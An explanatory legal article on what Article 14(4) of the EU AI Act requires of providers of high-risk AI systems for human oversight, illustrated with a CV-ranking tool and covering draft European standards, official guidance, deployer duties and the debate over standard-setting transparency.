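# Designing high-risk AI so that people can oversee it: provider duties under Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act

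## What does Article 14(4) require of a provider, and from when?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk system while it is in use. Article 14(4) lists what those people must be able to do, and the system's provider must make this possible.

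Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads and scores job applications, then ranks the applicants. A supermarket chain licenses the tool to fill warehouse jobs. One of the chain's recruiters works through the ranking and decides whom to invite. This is a high-risk use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

The software company is the provider. Article 3 defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). The chain is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority and for professional purposes. The recruiter is the overseer, whom the Act calls one of the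 "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The applicants have no part in oversight, but the chain must tell them that it is using the tool on them.

An organisation can hold more than one of these roles. If the chain drops the vendor and builds its own ranking agent on a general-purpose chatbot, it becomes a provider. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, uses nearly the same example, an agent that sifts CVs, to show how firms can take on a developer's duties without ever meaning to develop AI. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the chain would have the same Article 14 duties towards its own recruiter as a vendor would.

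### From the general duty to the five capabilities

The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 gives the provider a general duty to design and develop a high-risk system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use. Because the duty includes interface tools, the law regulates the recruiter's screen as well as the model that produces the scores.

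Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The vendor defines the intended use in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. One foreseeable misuse of the ranking tool would be for a busy chain to reject everyone below a certain score without anybody looking at the applications. Paragraph 2 also singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a vendor can't offer oversight as a substitute for making the tool reasonably accurate and testing it well.

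Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must either build these measures into the system or identify them for the deployer to carry out.

Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the overseer must be in a position to do.

Under point (a), the overseer must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor its operation, so that she can detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Our recruiter would need to know, for instance, that the vendor tested the tool mostly on office jobs and hardly at all on warehouse work. She would also need a way to notice that applicants with foreign diplomas have all dropped to the bottom of the list since last week's update.

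Point (b) requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. It requires only awareness and does not mention reducing the bias. The word "remain" suggests that this awareness should last through months of daily use, which a single warning on the first day may not achieve.

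Under point (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. A score of 82 could mean that the applicant resembles people the chain hired before, or that the application matches 82% of the terms in the job advertisement. A recruiter who takes the score for an 82% chance of good performance at work has misunderstood it, even if the tool computes every score as intended.

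Point (d) covers the power to go against the system "in any particular situation". The recruiter can decide not to use the tool for a given vacancy. She can disregard a ranking by leaving it unused, or override it by inviting the applicant in 212th place. She can also reverse it by undoing an effect it has already had, such as a rejection that has gone out. Reversal is the hardest of these to design for, because the tool has to keep track of what followed from each output.

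Point (e) concerns the running system rather than a single output. The overseer must be able to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the system must then come to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement is meaningful for hiring software as well as for factory robots. If the tool sends rejections automatically and the recruiter stops it halfway through a batch, a safe state would probably mean that it sends no more messages and holds the unprocessed applications for a person to handle. If the tool crashed and lost those applications, it would not have halted in a safe state.

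Article 14(5) adds a separate rule for remote biometric identification. At least two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### What "enabled" and "as appropriate and proportionate" do

Under the sentence that introduces the five points, the system "shall be provided to the deployer in such a way that" overseers "are enabled" to do what those points list. The provider must therefore have done its part by the time the chain receives the tool, with its screens, controls and documentation. A vendor that ships a ranking nobody can change cannot defend itself by arguing that the chain might have added an override later, unless the vendor had identified that measure beforehand as one for the chain to implement.

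The same sentence limits the provider's duty to enabling the overseer, so the provider does not have to guarantee that she succeeds. If the vendor gives the recruiter a clear account of what the scores mean and an override that works, and she still approves every ranking without reading it, her conduct alone does not put the vendor in breach.

This offers vendors only limited reassurance. Article 14(1) requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and an override eleven screens deep is of little practical use. If recruiters in a trial hardly ever found it, an authority could reasonably conclude that the vendor had not enabled anyone to oversee the system. It is still unclear how heavily evidence of actual behaviour will count against a provider, because the duty does not apply yet and no authority has ruled on it.

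The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify "enabled". Read literally, they let the form and extent of each capability vary according to what suits the system and what its risks justify. A recruitment tool that produces one ranked list overnight and sends nothing to anyone can have a far simpler stop procedure than a surgical robot. But it may well need more work on automation bias than the robot, because it only makes recommendations and a tired recruiter can follow them all day without questioning them.

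### The neighbouring duties and the fine

Article 14 works alongside several other requirements. Article 9 on risk management, reprinted by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires the provider to test the system before release to find the most suitable measures against its risks. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that inform the deployer, in particular, of the system's intended purpose and proper use. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the chain, as deployer, must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support.

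Articles 14 and 26 depend on each other in practice, because the vendor can put an override on the screen, but only the chain can give the recruiter permission to use it and enough time to read the applications.

A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, the figures a guide in the National Law Review gives for high-risk obligations. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the lower applies to small and medium-sized firms and to the new category of "small mid-caps" just above them. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000.

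National market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement. The most important exception for hiring software is that the Commission's AI Office has sole competence when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. This would apply, for example, to a large language model developer that sold its own tool for ranking candidates.

### The dates

None of this binds a provider yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both dates. It is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include our ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of a product in Annex I. The recitals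 attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Legal 500 notes that the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, and it advises companies not to count on another extension.

Article 111(2), as amended, exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council regulation apply this exemption to the type and model of a system, not to each copy. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its ranking tool in October 2027, it may keep selling the same design to new customers after December without meeting Article 14. The chain could buy the tool in 2029 and lawfully receive it with no override.

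How much this rule matters will depend on how often the design changes. A significant change triggers all the duties, including conformity assessment, and vendors rarely leave commercial software unchanged for long. Still, the rule gives providers some reason to launch early and then put off redesigns that would improve oversight. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

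Article 14 does not apply directly to machinery, because the Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. For example, if a robot arm has an AI component that detects people nearby and slows the arm down, its manufacturer's oversight duty will come from machinery law, once the Commission has added requirements there that reflect those of the AI Act. The Commission must add them through delegated acts (secondary legislation that it adopts itself), which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own standards on AI, manufacturers can rely on those made for the AI Act.

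Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission may limit how far Articles 9 to 15 apply to a product in Section A, such as a medical device, where the product's own safety law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, so a company that makes diagnostic software can't yet be sure that Article 14 will fully apply to it.

### Does a human decision-maker take the tool out of the high-risk class?

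A vendor might argue that these duties don't apply to it because its tool only makes suggestions and the recruiter decides.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, reject that argument. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change the purpose and area for which a system is intended, and so does not affect its classification. The provider of a high-risk system must make human oversight possible, but doing so does not move the system into a lower class.

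The draft is not binding, but the text of the Act supports it. Article 14(4)(b) applies "in particular" to systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions that people make. If a system fell outside the high-risk class simply because a person makes the final decision, those words would cover almost no systems.

Under an exception in Article 6(3), an Annex III system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk class, provided that the provider documents its assessment and registers the system. A program that only converts CVs into a uniform layout might qualify. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, which in EU data protection law means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects of someone. It is hard to see how a tool could score applicants for their suitability without doing that.

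Under the draft, a vendor also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use if its marketing promotes them. Splitting the tool into several modules does not avoid the rules either, if their combined output materially influences the decision about an applicant.

The Commission has yet to confirm any of this. It missed the original deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines and then put the draft out for consultation. The consultation was to close on 23 June according to Data Protection Report, but closed in July according to Legal 500. The Commission had not adopted the final version by 20 November 2026, the date of the Legal 500 article.

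## What do the draft European standard and official guidance add?

Article 14(4) requires the vendor of our ranking tool to give the recruiter a working override, but it doesn't specify how fast she must be able to step in or how to test whether she relies too much on the scores. EU product law has left such technical detail to harmonised standards since 1985. The European Commission described this arrangement in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

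### How a standard gains legal effect

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on AI. It amended the request in 2025. In its FAQ on the standards, the Commission lists ten subjects, including risk management, transparency and human oversight.

CEN and CENELEC do the drafting in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom, appoint its experts. Commission officials attend as observers and explain what the law requires, but they have no vote and write none of the text. Seven officials had registered as observers by the time of the reply to the Ombudsman.

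A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment through a national body. For a draft standard on quality management, the national bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment, according to adamleonsmith's Substack post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. After the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC members normally hold a formal vote and ratify the text.

Ratification alone gives the standard no legal effect under the Act, because the Commission must first assess it. Some criteria on the Commission's planned checklist are demanding. For example, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people must be able to reproduce the tests. Requirements must also concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company. This last criterion is hard to apply to human oversight, which depends so much on the person doing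 it.

If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers. In practice, this shifts the burden of proof. If our vendor had built its override to a cited standard, an authority that thought the override inadequate would have to show that it breached the Act. Using a standard is voluntary, but without one the vendor would have to make its own case that its design complied with the Act.

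If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a cited standard doesn't fully meet the law's requirements, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the draft on human oversight covers

The draft European standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026 ("prEN" marks a draft), the third part of an "AI trustworthiness framework". According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. The draft is primarily for providers.

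DIN sells the text from €105.20 and publishes the table of contents free as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires or which clauses contain requirements. Standards usually mark a requirement with "shall" and a recommendation with "should", and a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" could contain either.

Clause 5, the main part of the draft, starts with risk management and has headings on identifying risk scenarios, on the "reaction timeframe", and on selecting and documenting measures. In ordinary usage, a reaction timeframe is the time a person has to act before harm occurs. For our ranking tool, this would depend on how the chain uses it. If the tool produces a list overnight and a recruiter reads it in the morning, she has hours to notice a mistake, but if it sends a rejection as soon as an application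 arrives, she has no time to step in. The draft evidently also considers systems too fast for a person to interrupt, because another heading reads "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The text of the clause determines whether the provider of such a system may do without live intervention or must compensate for it elsewhere.

The draft then sorts oversight measures into three categories. The examples here are ours, not the draft's.

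- Retrospective review: once a month, the recruiter goes back over a sample of rejected applications.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the tool warns her when the scores of applicants with foreign diplomas suddenly drop, and she decides whether to hold the batch.
- Continuous monitoring: somebody watches the tool for as long as it runs.

The categories differ in how much harm can happen before a person reacts and in how much of that person's time they take up. A monthly review takes little time, but it can't stop a rejection that went out three weeks ago. Article 14 contains no such classification. The categories could give a vendor and an authority a common vocabulary for arguing about whether a measure suits the risk.

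A separate clause covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, with headings on the conditions for doing so, "limitations on residual risk" and notifications. Later clauses cover automation bias, the interpretation of outputs, and the functions that let the "designated person" (the draft's term for the overseer) intervene. The four functions are disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition, and each has its own heading.

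The table matches the headings to the five points of Article 14(4) by subject. The draft has its own correspondence table in Annex ZA. If the Commission cites the standard, that annex will show which legal requirements the standard's clauses cover.

| Point of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Headings on the same subject in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | 5.3.2 Retrospective review; 5.3.3 Alert-triggered intervention; 5.3.4 Continuous monitoring; 5.6.2 Training material; 6.1 Instructions for use |
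| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | 5.5.1 Awareness of automation bias; 5.5.2 Testing for automation bias |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | 5.6.1 Output interpretation support; 5.6.2 Training material |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | 5.7.2 Disregard; 5.7.3 Override; 5.7.4 Reverse |
| (e) | Intervene in the operation or stop the system in a safe state | 5.3.3 Alert-triggered intervention; 5.7.5 Safe state transition |

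The headings match point (a) least closely. None mentions the system's capacities and limitations, perhaps because JTC 21 is dealing with them elsewhere. The Commission's request covers information about what a system can and can't do mainly under transparency, which is a separate subject. Point (d) also has a small gap, since no heading covers the decision not to use the system.

The draft appears to go further on automation bias than the awareness that point (b) requires, because it also has a heading on testing for the bias. If that clause contains a firm requirement, a vendor that wanted the presumption of conformity would need test results as well as an on-screen warning. But the clause takes up less than one page, compared with about two for retrospective review, so it can't describe a test in much detail.

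Remote biometric identification, for which Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match, has the longest run of headings of any single kind of system. These headings include the independence of the reviewers and "Manual reviewer competency requirements". The Commission may object to the second, because its checklist rules out requirements on a company's competence. It would probably accept a duty on the provider to state what skills a reviewer needs more readily than a duty on the deployer to employ people with those skills.

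### Where the draft stands, and the standard that got there first

BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British edition of the draft to 30 July 2026. DIN followed on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. BSI's comment page shows only four comments on a draft that could define human oversight across the EU, though people can also comment by email or through other national bodies. JTC 21 may still change any clause in response to the enquiry. A vendor can use the draft now to check its design for obvious gaps, but this gives the vendor no legal protection.

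One AI Act standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure its systems comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as the first standard the Commission has cited for the Act and notes that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, on quality management. Our vendor could therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still ship a ranking that nobody can override, and it would have no presumption of conformity with Article 14.

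EN 18286 is also a rough guide to how long the remaining steps take. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, almost nine months before the standard became applicable. At the same pace, the oversight standard would become applicable around the end of June 2027, five months before Article 14 starts to apply to hiring tools. That would leave little time for a vendor that had waited for the final text before designing its controls. This estimate may also be optimistic, because the Commission has to be satisfied with each standard separately. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

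The timetable has already slipped. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A year later WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in the committee's work, expected the remaining standards by early 2027.

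A vendor will also need the companion standard on risk management, since clause 5.2 of the oversight draft is headed "Risk-management integration". CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the companion standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027. The Commission first proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported, but the final law has fixed dates.

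### International standards on the same subject

Two documents from ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, cover similar topics. Neither gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but a vendor can use them as engineering advice.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (April 2024), is a technical specification on controllability, or how far a person or another outside agent can direct an AI system. According to the AI Standards Hub's summary, its central ideas are that designers should identify where someone can observe the system's state, where the system moves from one state to another, and where control passes between the system and a person.

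Suppose our ranking tool is halfway through sending 400 rejections when the recruiter notices a mistake. To take control properly, she needs to see how many messages have gone out (the state), the tool must be able to pause without losing applications (the transition), and it must be clear that she now handles the rest (the transfer). A vendor that worked through this sequence would have done much of the thinking needed for points (d) and (e), even though the document predates the Act.

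ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), builds on that specification and is closer to Article 14 in subject. DIN invited comments on a draft until 16 February 2026. The scope statement defines human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems, and the guidance applies to all types of organisation throughout a system's life cycle. Because the document contains guidance rather than requirements, it could not support a presumption of conformity in that form even if CEN and CENELEC adopted it.

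European standards bodies can adopt international standards as European ones, and the Commission prefers international standards where they fit. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known one on AI management, did not fit because its objectives and concept of risk differ from the Act's. The Commission therefore asked for a new quality management standard, which became EN 18286. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can still build on that work, because the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has an annex on how the two standards correspond.

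### What official guidance adds

The most specific official account of what an oversight standard should achieve is *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published shortly after the Act became law. The centre accepts that no standard can list the right oversight measures for every AI system, because a suitable measure might be an explanation technique, a better screen or a training course. It therefore expects the standard to govern how providers choose, implement and test measures.

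The centre is particularly firm that the standard should set criteria for testing how well oversight measures prevent or reduce risks, "involving natural persons as required". For our vendor, this would mean watching recruiters use the override on realistic applications, including some that the tool has ranked badly, rather than only checking that the button changes the database.

The draft's table of contents is only partly reassuring by this measure. It has a heading on selecting and documenting measures, as the centre wanted, but "testing" appears only in the heading on automation bias. Other clauses may well include tests of the override, the alerts or the stop procedure. If they don't, a provider could follow the standard without finding out whether overseers catch mistakes, and the Commission would have good reason to send the standard back.

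The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but it said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps left by the delays and would reconsider common specifications if it found a finished standard unsatisfactory.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide on human oversight, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, covered the topic in a 2025 issue of its TechDispatch series. This advice can help a provider design its controls and explain its choices, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

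### The dispute over who writes the standards

Some choices in an oversight standard are not purely technical. The draft has a heading on how much residual risk may remain when a provider leaves measures to the deployer. In hiring, this includes the risk that qualified people are turned down because nobody caught a mistake. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights.

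Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, tried to identify the members of JTC 21. It counted 143, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Civil society accounted for 9% (Euronews, 2025). WITNESS, which joined through BSI in March 2026, also describes the meetings as overwhelmingly full of company representatives, and attributes this to the time and technical knowledge that participation takes. WITNESS contributes to work on computer vision and the marking of AI-generated content, so it is not describing the group that wrote the oversight draft.

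The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because an independent consultant could count as business in the first and as an independent in the second, and the questionnaire covered only those who answered it. Outsiders can't resolve the difference, because the official list of members omits their employers and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

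The observatory complained to the Ombudsman in 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, *James Elliott Construction* (2016) and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which treat harmonised standards as part of EU law. In the 2024 judgment, the court found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them.

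In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce. In its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text against the law, but still claimed no power over technical content. It also argued that a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the court's reasoning on access does not extend to drafts and minutes. Releasing them, it added, would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

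CEN and CENELEC referred to their internal rules, which limit working documents to the cooperating bodies, and to the public enquiry, which is open to everyone. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

The Commission's best argument is that if JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, companies that make AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose people who know how to build them. But this does not justify keeping affiliations secret, because a company's engineer can help write the clause on overrides even if the public knows who employs her. The Commission's only comment on publishing the membership was that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

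In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness. But she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

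On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The German enquiry on the oversight draft had closed seven weeks earlier. Greater transparency would come too late for people who commented there without knowing who had written the text, but it could still cover the revisions that JTC 21 makes in response to their comments.

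## Which measures must be built in, and which can be left to the deployer?

The vendor of our ranking tool can build some oversight measures into the software and leave others to the supermarket chain. Article 14(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, allows both. Point (a) covers measures the provider builds into the system "when technically feasible", such as a button that withdraws a rejection. Point (b) covers measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", such as a monthly review of rejected applications.

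In both cases, the provider must identify the measure before it markets the system or puts it into service. The vendor can't sell the tool and wait for complaints before telling customers that they should be reviewing rejections. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide to Article 14, therefore treats even the measures that deployers carry out as the provider's responsibility. According to the guide, a written procedure for human checks of the output is not enough, because the system has to make those checks possible.

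### Can the provider choose freely?

Article 14(3) lets providers ensure oversight through "either one or both" types of measure. There are two ways to read this.

On a free-choice reading, the vendor may use whichever type of measure it prefers. If recruiters need to know what a score means, the vendor could explain each score on the screen, or show only the score and have the chain run a course. appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* comes close to this view, since it lists built-in features, instructions for use and company training as alternative ways to keep an overseer informed. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, also presents the two types as alternatives and expresses no preference.

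In an online explanation of Article 14, SAIG reads the rule as requiring the provider to build in whatever oversight measures it feasibly can, and allowing it to leave only the rest to the deployer.

The wording of Article 14(3) doesn't settle whether providers must build in oversight measures whenever this is technically feasible. The words "when technically feasible" would add very little if providers could always choose deployer measures instead, since nobody expects a company to build the impossible. But "either one or both" would be a strange way to say that feasible technical measures always come first.

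Article 9(5), on risk management, is more helpful. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those "that cannot be eliminated" where appropriate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The paragraph states no explicit order among these measures, and VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) maintains that Article 9 sets no priority among them. But the duty to design risks out goes as far as technology allows, so a provider cannot meet it by training deployers instead.

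VDE classes human oversight as an external risk control, and Article 9(5) requires controls only "where appropriate", a looser test than technical feasibility. This weakens the argument for the technical-first reading, because a provider could argue that a training course is the more appropriate control even when it could have built an on-screen explanation.

Machine safety has a stricter rule, and a reason for it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft of a new edition of the basic standard ISO 12100, requires designers to reduce risk in three steps. Suppose a press could crush a worker's hand:

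1. Safe design: the designer makes the gap too narrow for a hand to enter.
2. Safeguards: if the press needs a wider gap, the designer adds a guard that stops the machine when someone opens it.
3. Information: the manual warns of the risk that remains and describes the training workers need.

Under the draft, information cannot replace the other two steps where they are practicable, because protection inherent in a machine usually keeps working, whereas guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. Designers must also account for the relatively low reliability of measures that depend on training, skill or the user's organisation.

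VDE reports that the draft European standard on AI risk management uses the same three stages. The table of contents that CEN-CENELEC released includes a clause headed "Hierarchy of risk control". If the final standard requires that order and the Commission cites the standard, a vendor that wants the presumption of conformity with Article 9 will have to follow the order, whichever reading of Article 14(3) is correct.

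The comparison with machinery is limited because an override protects an applicant only if the recruiter uses it, whereas a guard works even when the worker isn't paying attention. Even a built-in oversight measure therefore still depends partly, as a warning does, on someone acting on it. A designer who followed the machinery approach would first ask whether the tool needs to send rejections by itself. If it does, she could make it hold each rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, rather than rely on a manual that tells recruiters to read everything.

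The Act's non-binding preamble also gives some support to building measures in. Under *Recital 73* (Mishcon de Reya), oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator.

On balance, the Act is better read as requiring providers to build in oversight measures wherever technically feasible, although no authority has ruled on this. The choice of reading hardly matters for overrides and stop controls, because a deployer can't add either to software it doesn't control. It matters more for explanations, alerts and practice exercises, where a provider could plausibly offer a course instead of a feature. A cautious provider would build in what it can and record why it left anything out.

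### What the deployer owes

Besides following the instructions for use, the chain must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 requires. This duty is more specific than the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which the Digital Omnibus relaxed. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that Article 4 now calls for providers and deployers to take measures that support AI literacy among their staff. A general introduction to AI might count towards the Article 4 duty, but it wouldn't teach a recruiter how to spot a bad ranking.

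Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The chain can therefore decide whether one recruiter does the monthly review or three share it, but it can't use a heavy workload as a reason to cancel the review.

The chain must monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when recruiters use it as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority. So if the chain noticed that the tool was marking down applicants with foreign diplomas, it could not keep using the tool and later argue in its defence that it had followed the instructions. After a serious incident, the chain must inform the vendor immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

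The chain has two further duties that help people check the tool later. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

### The ranking tool, divided between vendor and chain

AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) is the most detailed official attempt to divide the work of human oversight between provider and deployer. The Spanish agency developed it with companies in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which firms try out the rules under official guidance. For each measure, the guide states what each should do. For example, the provider supplies the interface, and the deployer trains the people who use it and tests what they have learned.

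AESIA lets the deployer decide how much the system may do without a person's approval, though for high-risk uses it generally recommends that a person approve every action. The provider supplies the technical means for the level the deployer chooses, but it also influences that choice through the modes it offers. If it ships a mode that sends rejections automatically, some deployers will switch it on, so the provider has to consider oversight when deciding whether to offer that mode.

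The table applies a similar division to our ranking tool. The entries are examples, and another hiring tool might need different ones. The practice mode in the second row is AESIA's idea. It produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment so that the chain can see whether its recruiters notice them.

| Capability in Article 14(4) | What the vendor builds in | What the chain does | What fails if the chain doesn't do it |
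|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | An account of the tool's known limits, and an alert when scores for a group of applicants suddenly shift | Trains recruiters on those limits and gives one of them time to investigate alerts | The alert appears, but nobody looks into it and the applicants stay at the bottom |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A practice mode with deliberately wrong rankings | Runs exercises before recruiters start and repeats them later | Nobody finds out which recruiters approve bad rankings |
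| (c) Interpret the output | A short explanation beside each score of what it measures | Teaches recruiters to use the explanation and drops any house rule that contradicts it | Recruiters treat 82 as an 82% chance of good performance because their manager does |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Controls to set a ranking aside, change it or withdraw a rejection | Lets recruiters use the controls without asking permission and accepts the extra time | The controls work, but recruiters are afraid to use them |
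| (e) Intervene or stop | A stop control that halts all messages and keeps unprocessed applications | Decides who may stop the tool and who then handles the applications | Nobody dares to stop the tool, or the applications sit unread until the vacancy closes |

The chain could partly make up for missing features in the first three rows. It could export the scores and look for sudden shifts in a spreadsheet, or write its own practice cases. It could not make up for the vendor leaving out a way to withdraw a message or stop the tool safely.

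The vendor depends just as much on the chain, because oversight could fail even if every feature in the second column worked perfectly. The draft European standard on oversight seems to account for this problem, since it sets conditions for leaving measures to the deployer.

### When the division doesn't work

Suppose the chain receives 3,000 applications for seasonal warehouse jobs and has one recruiter to handle them. The instructions require her to read every application the tool proposes to reject. If the tool proposes to reject nearly all of them and she spends three minutes on each, she needs about 150 hours, or four working weeks. The jobs start in ten days, so she approves the list without reading every application.

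The chain has probably breached Article 26 here, because it neither followed the instructions nor gave her the necessary support. But the vendor may also be at fault. Article 9(5) requires providers to consider the knowledge and training they can expect of the deployer, and the context in which people will presumably use the system. A vendor that sells to retailers should expect seasonal peaks and small recruitment teams. It could make the tool release rejections only as fast as recruiters open the applications, so that a staff shortage would delay rejections instead of leaving them unreviewed. The chain might well dislike this, and the ISO draft warns designers that people have an incentive to get around safeguards that slow their work.

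If the chain runs the tool on its own servers, the vendor may never learn that recruiters approve rankings in a few seconds. Article 9 requires the vendor to evaluate risks revealed by its monitoring after the sale, but much of the information has to come from the chain, which has little reason to report that its recruiters are careless.

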